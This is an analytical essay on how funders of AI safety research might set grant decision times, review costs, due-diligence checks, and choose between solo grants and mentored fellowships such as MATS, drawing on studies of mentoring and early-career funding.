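Public agencies can be quick too. SPRIND, the German government's agency for disruptive innovation, took two weeks and two days from the deadline to the final decision in one competition, according to Marginal Revolution's *The Continuing Influence of Fast Grants*. It evaluated applicants in two stages and held all the finalists' pitches in the last two days. Some of the teams it funds had been waiting more than two years for answers from other public funders. The Federation of American Scientists' *Enabling Faster Funding Timelines in the National Institutes of Health* calls for the NIH to make its rapid pandemic programme permanent.

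### How long alignment funders take

Bergal and colleagues reported that the Long-Term Future Fund's median response time was 29 days between January 2022 and April 2023. Its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, prioritizes quick and reliable answers because applicants who can't get money in time may choose a PhD or a safer job. But EA Funds declined to promise a response time at the launch, warned that the first few months would be slower, and said it would publish figures in a later quarterly report.

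Other funders have published target decision times. *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai* (Brooks, 2026) announced a round that aimed to decide by 28 July on applications received by 13 July. Oliver Habryka's *Launching Lightspeed Grants* announced an earlier scheme that offered to answer urgent applications in 14 days.

| Funder | Time to a decision | Target or record |
|---|---|---|
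| Long-Term Future Fund, 2022–23 | Median of 29 days | Record |
| Lightspeed Grants, urgent requests | 14 days | Target |
| Lightspeed Grants, other requests | 30 to 60 days | Target |
| grantmaking.ai, July 2026 | About 15 days after the priority deadline | Target |
| Astralis Foundation, autumn 2026 | First reply in 4 weeks, decision in 8 | Target |
| Lightcone Commons, quarterly rounds | Two months after the deadline | Target |
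| Lightcone Commons, direct grants | One to two weeks | Target for later rounds |

An applicant's wait also includes the time until the next deadline and the time between approval and payment. At Lightcone Commons, someone who just misses a deadline waits five months for an answer, and the money can take another month. The Long-Term Future Fund's managers recommended $13.0 million in grants in those 16 months, and the fund had paid out $12.2 million of that by the time of its report.

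A median also doesn't show the longest waits. Some Long-Term Future Fund applicants reported waiting three or four months and getting no reply to their emails. Fund staff once gave a median of 15 days for applications from the previous 30 days, but that figure excluded anyone who had been waiting for more than a month. A fund should instead take everyone who applied between, say, three and nine months ago, and publish how long it took to answer half, 80% and 95% of them.

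### Where the time goes

An application that takes three and a half hours to review spends nearly all of a 29-day wait in a queue. At the Long-Term Future Fund, the chair, outside advisers and lawyers might each have to look at an application after the managers had voted, and each handover added another wait.

A simple rule from queueing theory connects the wait to the backlog:

average number waiting = applications per day × average days each one waits

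In early 2023 the fund received 90 applications a month, or about three a day. If the average wait was 29 days, about 87 applications were waiting at any time. The real number was probably higher, because 29 days is the median wait, and a few very long waits pull the average above the median.

Staff who can review 90 applications a month can keep up with new ones whether 87 or 20 are waiting. Reducing the backlog from 87 to 20 would cut the average wait to about a week and take at most 235 extra hours of reviewing, a one-time expense of up to about $23,500 at $100 an hour. The wait would stay short only if capacity kept up with demand. Applications to the Long-Term Future Fund had risen from 35 a month in late 2021, so the fund needed to more than double its capacity to stop the queue growing.

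### Speed or certainty

*Uncommon career advice*, a post by someone who had run a grant-funded AI safety project, argues that certainty matters more than speed. Its author would rather expect a decision in 90 days and get it in 85 than expect it in 30 and get it in 35. Publishing a median decision time doesn't help much, because an applicant who has waited five days longer than the median still can't tell whether to send a reminder. The author wants funders to hold fixed rounds and set decision dates they can easily meet.

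The author had lost sleep over late decisions and eventually shut the project down, partly to avoid applying for grants again. Several other applicants with bad experiences then got in touch, including some who had won grants but never reapplied. People with good experiences had less reason to write, so these accounts can't show how common the problem was. But a fund's satisfaction survey has the opposite bias, since applicants who have given up may not answer it.

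A fund manager replied that some of the most valuable grants need a very quick decision, and that some applications take far longer to evaluate than others. In a fixed round, easy applications wait for the hard ones. The author answered that different funds should serve these needs, though one fund can also serve both by running two processes.

The point about late decisions is right, but it underrates how much speed matters to people with no income. An employed engineer can easily wait 90 days if she knows the date, but someone with two months of savings will have to find a job first, even if the fund decides on time.

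### What more reading costs

Suppose a fund gets 1,000 applications a year and makes 100 grants of $40,000, for a total of $4 million. If one careful reading takes an hour and a half at $100 an hour, it costs $150. Going from one reader per application to three would then cost another $300,000 a year, or 7.5% of the grant money. Going from three to ten would cost another $1.05 million, or 26%.

Adding readers improves the choice of recipients but leaves less money for grants. The table below fixes the total budget at $4.45 million, enough for 100 grants and three readers. It assumes a single-reviewer reliability of 0.2 and, as in the lottery example, that each standard deviation of quality multiplies the value of someone's work by five. The unit of value is the work of one average applicant.

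| Readers per application | Cost of reading | Grants the rest pays for | Total value if a large panel's verdict is right | Total value if that verdict correlates at 0.5 with quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $150,000 | 107 | 301 | 189 |
| 3 | $450,000 | 100 | 410 | 225 |
| 10 | $1,500,000 | 74 | 465 | 221 |

Three readers are clearly better than one in both columns. Ten are worth their cost only if reviewers' shared opinions predict research outcomes very well, and the evidence from NIH and NeurIPS gives little reason to expect that. A fund can also save money by screening applications first. If short readings removed 600 weak applications, three full readings of each of the other 400 would cost only $180,000.

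Real schemes often spend less than this on review. Lightspeed Grants paid five evaluators $20,000 each to help distribute about $10 million, and running the round took roughly eight months of staff time. Habryka thought he would need about $500,000 a year to keep it going. The 5% fee at Lightcone Commons is $2,000 on a $40,000 grant. With ten applicants per grant, that is $200 per application, barely enough for one careful reading. Funds that make small grants should therefore expect higher overheads than funds that make large ones, and should explain this to their donors.

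### What a month's wait costs

Brooks's example of what someone might need to leave a job for research was $30,000 for six months, or $5,000 a month. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 applicants have no income and put off looking for other work until they hear back. If each could otherwise have earned $5,000 a month, waiting an extra month costs them $1.5 million in total, five times the cost of the two extra readers. If they succeed at the same rate as everyone else, 90% of that cost falls on people the fund will reject. The fund should therefore send clear-cut rejections as soon as it decides on them, instead of holding every letter until the end of the round.

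Waiting does less harm to the fund. If one in ten of its chosen recipients takes another job during the month and the fund replaces them with the next people on its list, the total value of its grants falls by about 5% with three readers. The loss would be larger if the strongest people left first, which is plausible because they have the most offers.

More careful review needs more people, but it doesn't need to take longer, because three people can read an application in the same week as easily as one can. In this example, reading every application three times takes 4,500 hours a year, or about nine people instead of three, each working ten hours a week. If a fund did have to choose, it might still accept a month's delay in return for two more readers, though the delay would hurt its applicants.

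Short forms save even more time. Fast Grants asked applicants to spend half an hour, Astralis asks for less than an hour if the applicant already has a project in mind, and Lightspeed Grants asked for one to two hours. If 1,000 people each spend two working days on an application, that totals 16,000 hours, more than three times as long as the readers spend on three full readings of each application.

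### Checks to keep

Some checks are worth doing even for a $2,000 grant. Most of these can wait until the fund has chosen its likely recipients, so they add little to the total cost.

| Check | What the fund does | Time per recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Holds a short video call, matches the name to the bank account, and confirms one claim about earlier work | 15 minutes |
| Legal status | Confirms the country, visa and tax position, and whether the funder may lawfully pay for the work | 20 minutes, longer for unusual cases |
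| Conflicts of interest | Asks everyone involved in the decision about ties to the applicant, and asks the applicant who else is paying | 5 minutes |
| Potential for harm | Has someone other than the main reader ask what could go wrong if the project succeeds or its results leak | 10 minutes |

These rough estimates add up to 50 minutes per grant, or about $8,300 a year for 100 grants. The checks would pay for themselves if they prevented one fraudulent $40,000 grant every five years, even without counting any harm they prevented.

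Legal checks cause the most trouble if the fund leaves them until last. Caleb Parikh's *Closing the LTFF* lists grants to individuals, grants to for-profit companies, and grants for work close to policy advocacy as legally complex. A fund should ask about these on the application form, so that a lawyer can start on the hard cases while the readers are still reading applications.

A fund should also say where it can send money. Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding* warns that it probably can't pay anyone in Russia or India. Lightcone Commons checks whether an individual's work counts as charitable and, if so, provides fiscal sponsorship, in which a charity takes legal responsibility for the project and passes on the money. A fund that hopes to find researchers in India should work out how to pay them before it advertises there.

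Astral Codex Ten turned down some applicants partly because of complicated conflicts of interest. A fund with an outside reader available could instead judge such applications on their merits.

Making applications public is another check that takes funders little effort, because anyone who knows a claim is false can point it out. Applications to grantmaking.ai are mostly public, and Brooks set aside $100,000 for the best commenters to give away as regrants. One commenter warned that reviewers might be swayed by the first few comments or by familiar names. Brooks agreed and said reviewers could see each other's scores in this round. As with panel discussions, collecting scores before reviewers see what others think would avoid most of that problem.

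### Checks to drop

Several common requirements add work without helping a fund choose better among small grants:

- *Itemised budgets for living costs.* A monthly amount and a number of months are enough.
- *Formal reference letters.* A quick ranking from one former supervisor is enough.
- *Personal statements and long literature reviews.* Both tell the reader little.
- *A new form for every funder.* Lightspeed Grants made its application highly compatible with the Long-Term Future Fund's.
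- *Meetings about clear decisions.* If three readers separately reach the same answer and nobody has raised a concern, they don't need to discuss it.
- *Receipts for rent and food.* The fund cares about the research, and checking receipts could easily cost more than it saves.

### Running two speeds at once

Lightcone Commons combines a slow round with fast grants by treating a fast grant as an advance. Suppose an individual with a budget pays a project $10,000 straight away, and the next round awards the project $40,000. The project gets another $30,000, and the other $10,000 goes back into that person's budget. If the round awards nothing, the budget stays $10,000 lower, so they have a reason to be careful.

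Noisy reviews make this incentive harsher than it looks. If someone as reliable as an ordinary reviewer and a committee of three each independently pick the top tenth of applicants, the committee will choose only about 21% of that person's picks. A good judge could therefore lose most of the budget through bad luck. Lightcone Commons encourages funders to refund part of the money for projects that nearly succeed in the round, and a small fund should do the same.

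A fund with 1,000 applications a year could use this procedure:

1. The form asks about the work, the people, the money and the legal details. It also asks when the applicant needs an answer, and what will happen if it comes later.
2. Within three working days, a staff member confirms that the application is in scope and gives the applicant a decision date.
3. Anyone who would have to abandon the project without quick money can ask for up to $10,000, either as a whole grant or as an advance on a larger one. One person who knows the subject decides within 14 days. Any project that could cause serious harm goes to the committee instead.
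4. All other applications, and requests for more than the advance, go into a round that closes every two months. Three people read and score each application that passes the screening, and the fund announces its decisions six weeks after the deadline. Someone who just misses a deadline waits three and a half months at most.
5. Staff begin the identity and legal checks on likely recipients in the fifth week, so that most of them get their money within a week of the decision.
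6. Every two weeks, someone looks at each application that has waited twice as long as the median. If the fund is going to miss a date, it tells the applicant beforehand and gives a new one.

The fund should set aside a fixed sum for fast grants, such as $400,000 of the $4 million, so that urgent requests can't use up the money for the rounds. Refusing an advance should not count against an applicant in the next round.

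### Signs that either speed is failing

The fund can test its fast decisions by having the committee score every urgent application without knowing which ones were funded. If the fast decision-makers are as reliable as ordinary reviewers and fund one urgent request in ten, the committee should score their recipients about half a standard deviation above the average urgent applicant. With 40 grants in a year, chance would rarely move that figure by more than 0.3 standard deviations. If the recipients scored close to the average, the fast decisions were probably little better than a lottery.

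Other signs are visible sooner. If most applicants say their request is urgent, the fund should tighten the test or speed up its rounds. If most of the fast money goes to people the decision-makers already knew, the fund needs different decision-makers. One harmful project that nobody questioned is reason enough to pause fast grants until the fund finds out why.

The rounds are too slow if finalists keep withdrawing to take other jobs, if more than about one decision in 20 comes late, or if the number of waiting applications grows from one round to the next. Staff should also check how often the final decision differs from what the first reader alone would have chosen. With a reliability of 0.2, the two should differ often. If they rarely differ, either the readers agree unusually well and the fund can use fewer of them, or they are copying each other.

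## A solo grant or a mentored programme

A fund can pay for a newcomer to work independently for six months, or steer them towards a fellowship where a senior researcher supervises them. A grant is cheaper and gives the researcher more freedom, while a fellowship adds a mentor and colleagues. But fellows must be admitted and usually have to relocate.

### What each form supplies

| | Solo grant | Mentored fellowship |
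|---|---|---|
| Money | Living costs, sometimes computing | Stipend and computing, often housing and meals |
| Feedback | Whatever the researcher can arrange | Regular meetings with a mentor, sometimes a research manager too |
| Direction | The researcher's own | The mentor's project, or one they shape together |
| Colleagues | None, unless the researcher finds some | A cohort in the same office |
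| Credentials | A grant that few employers will recognise | A known programme and a reference from the mentor |
| Choice of place and dates | Nearly complete | Little |

Mentors can provide resources and contacts as well as feedback. Dan Valentine, a former MATS fellow who now works at Anthropic, says in MATS's *Launch your career in AI alignment & security* that his mentor discussed the research at length, got the team access to more models and computing, and introduced them to people who became collaborators. A solo grant can pay for the computing but not for the introductions.

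Fellowships give researchers little time. Someone who spends the first month of a 12-week programme choosing a question has used up a third of it. MATS has required fellows to submit a research plan, with outputs and deadlines, one month into the in-person phase. That deadline suits an experiment with a clear design better than a problem nobody has yet stated clearly.

### Whether good mentors produce good researchers

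The best evidence comes from the Nazi government's expulsion of mathematics professors from German universities. Some doctoral students lost excellent teachers for reasons unrelated to the students' ability, and Waldinger (2010), in *Quality matters*, used this to measure what the teachers had contributed. A one-standard-deviation improvement in faculty quality raised a student's chance of publishing the dissertation in a top journal by 13 percentage points, and the chance of becoming a full professor by 10.

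According to Times Higher Education, the students of highly cited professors suffered most, and Waldinger ruled out the possibility that this was only because each remaining professor had more students. *Peer Effects in Science*, which uses the same dismissals, reports that established professors' output depended on the quality of their co-authors, wherever those co-authors worked, and not on the quality of the local department. A newcomer without a network therefore probably gains much more from a fellowship than a professor on sabbatical would.

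These students spent years in their departments, though, while a fellowship lasts a few months, so its effect could be much smaller.

Other studies are larger but less convincing, because good mentors attract good students. To address this, *Early coauthorship with top scientists predicts success in academic careers* (Li, Aste and colleagues, 2019) compared junior scientists who had a top-cited co-author with closely matched peers who did not. The first group's later papers received 15% to 38% more citations, depending on the field.

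The advantage was greatest for people with no other early advantages. Among those outside the top tenth for papers, citations and institutional prestige, 27.2% of those with a top co-author became top-cited scientists themselves, compared with 15.7% of those without one. Among people in the top tenth on all three measures, a top co-author made no difference. Selection could still explain part of the gap. A top co-author also isn't essential, since *Early-career factors largely determine the future impact of prominent researchers* reports that only 27% of prominent researchers had written a paper with another prominent researcher in their first five years.

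Studies of ordinary mentoring find modest benefits. *Promoting professional identity, motivation, and persistence* cites a meta-analysis of 166 studies in which having a mentor correlated at 0.19 with academic success and −0.11 with dropping out. By contrast, *Mentorship, memory, and honor* cites research in which the students of future prizewinners were two to four times as likely to win prizes or reach similar distinction. Future prizewinners can choose their students, so that figure is weak evidence of what a mentor adds.

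### How selection can look like teaching

A selective programme would have impressive alumni even if it taught them nothing. Suppose a fifth of all applicants would become productive researchers without any help, and a programme takes the top 6% by a score that correlates at 0.4 with ability, about as well as the best hiring methods do. If scores and ability follow bell curves, nearly half of its fellows would become productive researchers without its help, more than double the rate among all applicants.

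Funders can also overrate mentors, because most studies of mentors leave out the students who gave up. Xing, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Academic mentees succeed in big groups, but thrive in small groups*, followed scientists in chemistry, neuroscience and physics and counted them as survivors if they later trained at least one student of their own. Among survivors, those from big research groups did better. But in the 1990s the survival rate in big groups was 30% to 40% lower than in small ones, and students of more productive mentors were also less likely to survive. A famous mentor with twelve students may therefore have impressive alumni even if the average student does poorly.

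Close supervision can also help researchers during training but not afterwards. Zeng, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Mentorship resources and citation-elite journal publication trajectories after training*, studied 239,931 pairs of mentors and students in the biosciences. Students who wrote a larger share of their papers with their mentor published more in highly cited journals during training, but less after graduating. *Should Young Computer Scientists Stop Collaborating with their Doctoral Advisors?* (2022) reports a similar pattern in computer science for people who keep publishing with their advisers. Neither result proves that collaboration caused the weaker later results, since people who find it hard to start their own projects may stay with their mentors longer. The pattern is still a good reason to judge a fellow by her work after the programme as well as by the paper she writes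 during it.

### The main programmes in 2026

| Programme | Length | Pay | Supervision | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, winter 2027 | 12 weeks | $1,250 a week, plus housing and meals | Mentor and research manager | Berkeley or London; remote only in exceptional cases |
| Anthropic Fellows | 4 months | $3,850 a week | Anthropic researchers | Berkeley or London |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | 21 weeks | $3,850 a week | OpenAI researchers | Berkeley or remote |
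| Astra | 5 months | $8,400 a month | Programme at Constellation, a safety research centre | Berkeley |
| LASR Labs | 13 weeks | £15,000, plus food | Small teams that take one project to publication | London |
| ERA | 10 weeks | Stipend, meals and travel | Mentors in safety and governance | Cambridge |

cleverhack cites estimates that the selective full-time programmes accept 3% to 10% of applicants and the Anthropic programme about 1.6%. Part-time remote programmes accept closer to 20%. In one of these, SPAR, people with jobs or courses work with a mentor for a few hours a week. A part-time programme can lead to a full-time one. Naci Cankaya, for example, did SPAR before MATS and now works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

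MATS has many more mentors per fellow than it used to. It began with 5 mentors for 30 fellows and later had 15 for 60. For summer 2026, it advertised 100 mentors for 120 places, but some mentors supervise jointly, so a fellow won't necessarily get five times as much attention as at the start.

Outcomes after the programmes vary more than the programmes themselves. MATS reports that over 80% of fellows receive a funded extension of 6 to 12 months. Anthropic has hired over 35% of its past fellows to work on safety full-time. The OpenAI programme is a pilot that runs until February 2027, so it has no alumni yet.

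Many MATS fellows end up on solo grants. MATS reports that of the 36 people in its spring 2024 extension, a third were doing independent research by that December, 22% were in PhD programmes, 6% were working at technical safety organisations and 17% had not found a job. A fund that supports only fellowships would leave some of these people without money just as they became able to work alone.

### What a fellowship place costs

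Ryan Kidd of MATS wrote in an appeal for its 2026 programmes that each additional fellow costs $40,800. This is the marginal cost for a programme that already has offices and staff. It is probably too low now, because the computing budget for 12 weeks has since doubled from $12,000 to $24,000. If fellows use all of it, an extra place costs about $53,000.

The average cost is much higher. The 2025 cash donations listed in MATS's *Financial Transparency* add up to $20.9 million. MATS was supporting 100 fellows twice a year, so that is about $104,000 per fellow. The true figure could be lower, because some of the money may have paid for growth in 2026. The $104,000 also covers the extension. If three quarters of fellows stay for another 6 to 12 months, the average is $9,000 to $14,000 per month of support.

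| Form of support | Length | Cost per person | What the figure leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solo grant | 6 months | $30,000 | Large computing bills, the fund's own staff |
| Additional MATS place | 12 weeks | $41,000 to $53,000 | Existing staff and offices, the extension |
| Average MATS fellow, 2025 | 12 weeks, plus an extension for most | About $104,000 | Mentors' research time |
| Anthropic fellow | 4 months | About $127,000 | Benefits, workspace, mentors' time |
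| OpenAI fellow | 21 weeks | About $150,000 | Workspace, mentors' time |

The last two rows add the stipend to roughly $15,000 a month for computing, using the rates in University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program* and Particle's *OpenAI Launches Paid Safety Fellowship for Independent AI Risk Research*. The companies pay these costs themselves, so the totals matter to a charitable fund only as a measure of its competition.

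The difference in cost between a solo grant and a fellowship looks larger than it is because the fellowship includes computing. If a solo researcher needed as much computing as MATS now offers, six months would cost about $80,000 instead of $30,000. A solo grant is good value for a theorist who works on paper and needs almost no computing.

Suppose a funder has $1 million, and a fifth of the people it backs would become productive researchers on solo grants. Thirty-three grants of $30,000 would produce between six and seven such people. To match that with extra MATS places at $40,800 each, mentoring would have to raise the success rate from 20% to 27%. At the average cost of $104,000 per place, the rate would have to rise to about 70%. Waldinger's results make the first improvement plausible, but nothing in the evidence on mentors supports the second. Funding one more place in a good existing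 programme is therefore much safer than starting a similar one, unless the new programme also produces valuable research.

However, a donor who pays for an extra place doesn't choose who gets it. In winter 2023–24, donations through Manifund paid for 8.5 additional MATS fellows, and MATS gave the places to the next people on its list. The fund still has to decide what to do about the person who applied to it.

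### The case for working alone

A mentored programme can only offer projects that a mentor is willing to supervise. If nobody senior works on an idea, a newcomer who wants to pursue it has no programme to join. A solo grant is then often the only way to test the idea.

John Wentworth is the best-documented example. In 2021 the Long-Term Future Fund gave him $35,000 to test the natural abstraction hypothesis, roughly the idea that very different minds will arrive at the same high-level concepts. Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) credits him with a large body of work that had already influenced leading safety researchers, and four of the fund's six managers gave the grant the highest possible score. By the following summer he was mentoring fellows at MATS. But Wentworth had shown he could work alone before this grant, so his success is weak evidence of how beginners would do.

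Several other successful researchers combined independent and mentored work. Joseph Bloom, whose interpretability tool is one of Manifund's hits, worked alone on a small grant and was also a MATS fellow under Neel Nanda. Marius Hobbhahn did independent alignment research, a PhD and a MATS fellowship before he co-founded Apollo Research. These careers suggest that funders should consider which form of support a researcher needs next, and expect some researchers to need both.

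Independent work is also open to people who can't move. Anthropic does not sponsor visas for fellows, who must already have or obtain permission to work full-time in the US, the UK or Canada. MATS helps with visas, but a parent who shares custody of a child can't spend three months in Berkeley even with a visa. A programmer in Lagos who can work well from home may be worth more to a funder than a slightly better one in San Francisco, because several programmes will compete for the programmer in San Francisco.

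### The case against working alone

Adam Gleave, a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund in 2021, applied a fairly high bar to long-term independent research because he thought it was hard to be productive in isolation. He made an exception for Adam Shimi, who received $60,000 for a year. Shimi already had a PhD in the theory of distributed computing, was looking for a job at an organisation, and was getting about an hour of informal mentoring a week from Evan Hubinger, an established alignment researcher. Few beginners have any of these advantages. Gleave thought the mentoring would provide accountability and an independent view.

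Weak feedback does the most damage at the start, when a researcher is choosing what to work on. Thomas Larsen, who joined MATS in 2022, says that without the programme he would have been teaching himself infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical theory of reasoning under deep uncertainty, because he liked the mathematics. He had no view about which parts of alignment mattered. He estimates he learnt more than three times as fast at MATS as he would have alone. Hobbhahn says Apollo almost certainly would not exist without MATS, because its founders got to know and trust each other there.

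MATS chose both testimonials for a page that recruits applicants, so they can't show what a typical fellow gains. But they describe specific problems that money doesn't solve. A solo researcher can spend four months on a question that a specialist could have talked her out of in an afternoon, and she may never meet the people she would have founded something with.

Working alone also makes it easier to leave projects unfinished. OpenAI expects every fellow to produce a substantial piece of work, such as a paper, a benchmark or a dataset, and a mentor will notice if the first draft is a month late. A solo grantee may owe only a short report. Even with supervision, many projects go unpublished. Over 65% of Anthropic's fellows have published work from the fellowship, and 75% of those in the spring 2024 MATS extension published something, counting blog posts and code. Without comparable figures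 for solo grants, it is hard to tell how much difference supervision makes.

Solo grants and mentored programmes may also attract different applicants. Gleave was often reluctant to pay for PhDs because the best students can usually get money elsewhere, which leaves a fund with people whom others have rejected. The same could now be true of solo grants, since many applicants will have tried for a fellowship first. But a rejection from a programme as selective as MATS should count very little against an applicant. A fund can ask applicants where else they applied and how far they got.

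### Whether mentors are the scarce input

People in alignment often argue that the number of good mentors limits how fast the field can grow. If so, every fellow in a mentored programme takes a place that someone else could have used, and a fund should keep mentored places for the people who need them most and give solo grants to the rest.

MATS's record suggests that willing mentors are less scarce than this implies. For its winter 2024–25 programme, 78 mentors applied, and MATS assembled a team of experts to choose among them. Earlier that year it had asked donors for money to add fellows at about $24,400 each, so at that point funding was limiting how many it could take. Gleave already thought in 2021 that mentorship might soon stop being a major bottleneck, because more senior safety researchers were graduating and looking for faculty jobs.

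Willing mentors may not be good ones, and the best will always be scarce, but a newcomer may not need the most eminent person available. *Advisor career stage and PhD advisee outcomes* (Hong, Liu and Ni, 2026) examined 250,838 pairs of advisers and PhD students at American universities. Students of early-career advisers published slightly more than students of late-career advisers, and their odds of getting a faculty job in the US were 27.5% higher. In most fields, senior advisers' students were more likely to go on working with their adviser's contacts.

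Early-career advisers probably had more time for each student and stronger reasons to publish, although the two groups of students may also have differed. The result fits the lower dropout in small research groups. A programme short of mentors could therefore recruit people two or three years into the field and give each of them one or two fellows, instead of asking a famous researcher to take eight. That researcher could still spend an afternoon a month with the whole group, which is enough to make introductions.

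### Whether programmes narrow the field

At Anthropic, mentors pitch project ideas that fit the company's overall research priorities, and fellows choose among them and help shape them. This gets people started quickly, but it also means that 200 newcomers have begun their careers on questions that fit one company's priorities.

MATS acknowledges a similar risk, that fellows might defer too much to their mentors. It tells fellows to learn their mentor's view of the problem without adopting it, houses fellows from different groups together, and has let several change mentors when their interests changed. Some fellows do pursue their own research interests. Jesse Hoogland, for example, joined a group studying deception in AI systems, became interested in how such systems develop during training, and now runs Timaeus, which is devoted to that subject.

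Hoogland's path resembles the most successful ones in other sciences. *The independence paradox in scientific careers* (Xing, Sun and colleagues, 2024) measured how far scientists moved from their mentors' topics in more than 500,000 mentor-mentee pairs in chemistry, neuroscience and physics. Scientists who moved a moderate distance were cited most. The most successful often began with topics that were sidelines for their mentors, then branched out into new ones.

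A programme could act on this by asking mentors to offer questions they find interesting but have no time for. The study is a poor guide to very unusual ideas, though. It covers only scientists who published at least 20 papers, so it leaves out people who became independent early and then gave up, and it relies on citations, which tend to be higher for popular topics. A hits-based funder may still want to back someone with a very unusual idea.

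The other worry is that programmes mainly supply AI companies with staff. Anthropic's figure of over 35% suggests that its fellowship works partly as a long job interview, which is a sensible way for a company to hire. Whether this is good for the world depends on how much safety researchers can achieve inside such a company. A charitable funder doesn't have to settle that question, because the company already has good reasons to pay for the fellowship. A charitable funder's money will usually achieve more when spent on work that no company has a reason to support, such as criticism of the companies themselves.

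Company fellowships also give outsiders limited access. Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* reports that fellows receive credits for the company's public models but can't use its internal systems. OpenAI announced the programme hours after *The New Yorker* reported that the company had dissolved two safety teams, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026). Fellows may still do excellent work there, but someone who wants to study how OpenAI treats safety should have another source of income.

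### Middle options

A fund can buy some of the benefits of a fellowship separately:

- *A paid adviser.* An hour a week for six months at $200 an hour costs $5,200. Shimi's arrangement with Hubinger was informal, but a paid adviser is less likely to drift away when busy. The applicant should name someone who has already agreed, and the fund should ask that person what they would advise the applicant to do first.
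- *A desk in a shared office.* In 2025 Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, gave $1.65 million to the London Initiative for Safe AI, which hosts LASR Labs among others. If that sum paid for 100 desks for a year, six months at one of them would cost about $8,200. This is good value for someone who lives nearby and knows nobody in the field.
- *A place in a university group.* The Long-Term Future Fund gave David Krueger up to $200,000 for PhD students and computing at his new laboratory in Cambridge. Gleave guessed that students from a safety-focused group would save six months to a year of reading after they graduated. The drawback is that a PhD takes years.
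- *A salaried residency.* MATS's *A home for long-horizon AI safety research that reduces catastrophic risk* offers up to 30 people a year between 6 and 24 months on their own research, at $155,000 to $285,000 a year. It describes its advisers as "a resource, not a line of oversight". They do sit on the panel that reviews residents' work after each block of about 12 weeks, however, as MATS's *How it works* explains, so residents have less freedom than solo grantees.

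A six-month grant of $30,000 costs about $43,000 once the fund adds an adviser and a desk. That is close to the price of an extra MATS place, which lasts half as long. The grant doesn't come with a cohort or the name of a well-known programme, but the fund can offer it to the person it has chosen, on any date and in any city with a suitable office.

### Three applicants

Suppose Amina has just finished a computer science degree in Manchester. She has one good course project, no papers, and no contacts in alignment. She asks a fund for six months' support to work on interpretability by herself. Applicants like her gain the most from a mentor, so the fund should encourage her to apply to every mentored programme she can attend. If she applies to four that each take 6% of applicants, and their decisions are independent, her chance of at least one place is only 22%.

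In the likelier case, the fund could pay for three months of work with an adviser she meets weekly. She would reproduce a published experiment and try one extension of it. This would cost about $18,000 and give her work to show when she applies to the next round of programmes. If the experiment yields nothing useful and her adviser sees little progress, she and the fund will have learnt this at little expense. A six-month solo grant would be the wrong choice for her because nobody would tell her if she had picked a bad question.

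Tomasz is a 36-year-old software engineer in Kraków with two children. He writes excellent code, has never done research, and can't relocate. He should keep his job at first and try a part-time remote scheme, where his chances are perhaps one in five. The curriculum of ARENA, a short course that trains engineers for alignment work, is free online, so he doesn't need a grant to study it. If he can cut his week to three days, a fund could pay for the hours his employer loses.

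If Tomasz finishes a small project this way, a six-month grant with an adviser makes sense, and the fund should add money for two or three visits to London or Berkeley to meet people. The OpenAI fellowship also accepts remote fellows. MATS's Bridge track is less suitable, because it is for people who already have research expertise (MATS). The fund should reconsider the grant if Tomasz dislikes open-ended work, which he can find out in the evenings without giving up a salary.

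Ruth, a 41-year-old logician with ten papers in pure mathematics, is the strongest candidate for a solo grant. She has an idea about how an AI system could reason about its own future versions, and two of the three alignment researchers who read her plan think it is a dead end. She has already shown that she can finish hard work alone, and a conventional mentor might spend the whole programme talking her into a different project.

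Ruth still needs to learn what the field already knows. *PIBBSS research residency 2026* describes a six-week placement in which mathematicians work with a mentor to turn their expertise into an alignment research proposal. The organisation Iliad then helps them approach outside funders. If Ruth can attend something like this first, her solo project will probably start from a better question. During the grant, the fund should pay one of the two sceptics to spend a few hours a month checking whether her proofs are correct and whether anyone has done the work before, but it should leave the choice of problem to her.

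## How much to give, for how long, and when to renew

A $30,000 grant pays for six months of a newcomer's work, but its effect on whether they are still doing research five years later may matter more. Several studies have measured such effects using regression discontinuity, a method that here compares applicants just above a science funder's cutoff with those just below it. The two groups should be almost equally good, so later differences should mostly come from whether they won the grant.

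### What early money does to a career

The NIH awards fellowships of up to three years to people who have just finished a PhD. *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2007) used applications from 1980 to 2000 to estimate that a fellowship raised the number of papers someone published over the next five years from 4.6 to about 5.3. That is a 15% increase, though Jacob and Lefgren call it roughly 20%. The abstract of their later paper, *The impact of NIH postdoctoral training grants on scientific productivity* (2011), rounds the gain up to one extra paper.

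The standard NIH research grant produced fewer extra papers per dollar than a fellowship. It averaged $1.7 million, and winners published about 1.2 more papers in five years than unsuccessful applicants, who typically published 14. That works out to about $1.4 million per extra paper. A fellowship cost at most about $150,000 in stipends at 2003 rates, or about $210,000 per extra paper.

One likely reason is that researchers who were turned down for a big grant found other money. Their papers were as likely as the winners' to list at least one funder. For a new PhD, the fellowship was probably the main or only income. An independent alignment researcher living on savings is more like the new PhD, so a small grant could make a larger difference to her than a large one makes to a professor.

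Fellowships also keep people in research. *The Impact of Postdoctoral Fellowships on a Future Independent Career* estimates that a fellowship raised the recipient's chance of later winning an NIH research award by 6.3 to 8.2 percentage points.

Winning a grant can help a researcher's career even when it doesn't improve their research. Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, studied a Dutch programme that gives recent PhDs €250,000. Over the next eight years, people who had barely won received about €180,000 more in grants than people who had barely lost, not counting the first grant. They were also more likely to become full professors (28% compared with 19%). But Bol and colleagues found no sign that the grant had led winners to publish more papers or receive more citations.

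Part of the explanation is that fewer of the narrow losers applied for the next grant up. Of the narrow losers, 40% applied and 10% won it, compared with 59% and 26% of the narrow winners. If the losers had applied as often as the winners and succeeded at their own rate of one in four, about 15% would have won. Applying less often therefore explains at least 30% of the gap. The rest may come from the prestige of the first grant, or from the time it gave winners to write a better proposal.

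The Dutch result seems unusually large. RoRI's *Largest study of its kind* describes a repeat of the analysis with more than 100,000 applications to six funders in four countries. Early winners again did better later, mainly because they applied more often. But among applicants close to the cutoff, 20% of winners and 18% of losers won later-career funding, a much smaller gap than in the Netherlands.

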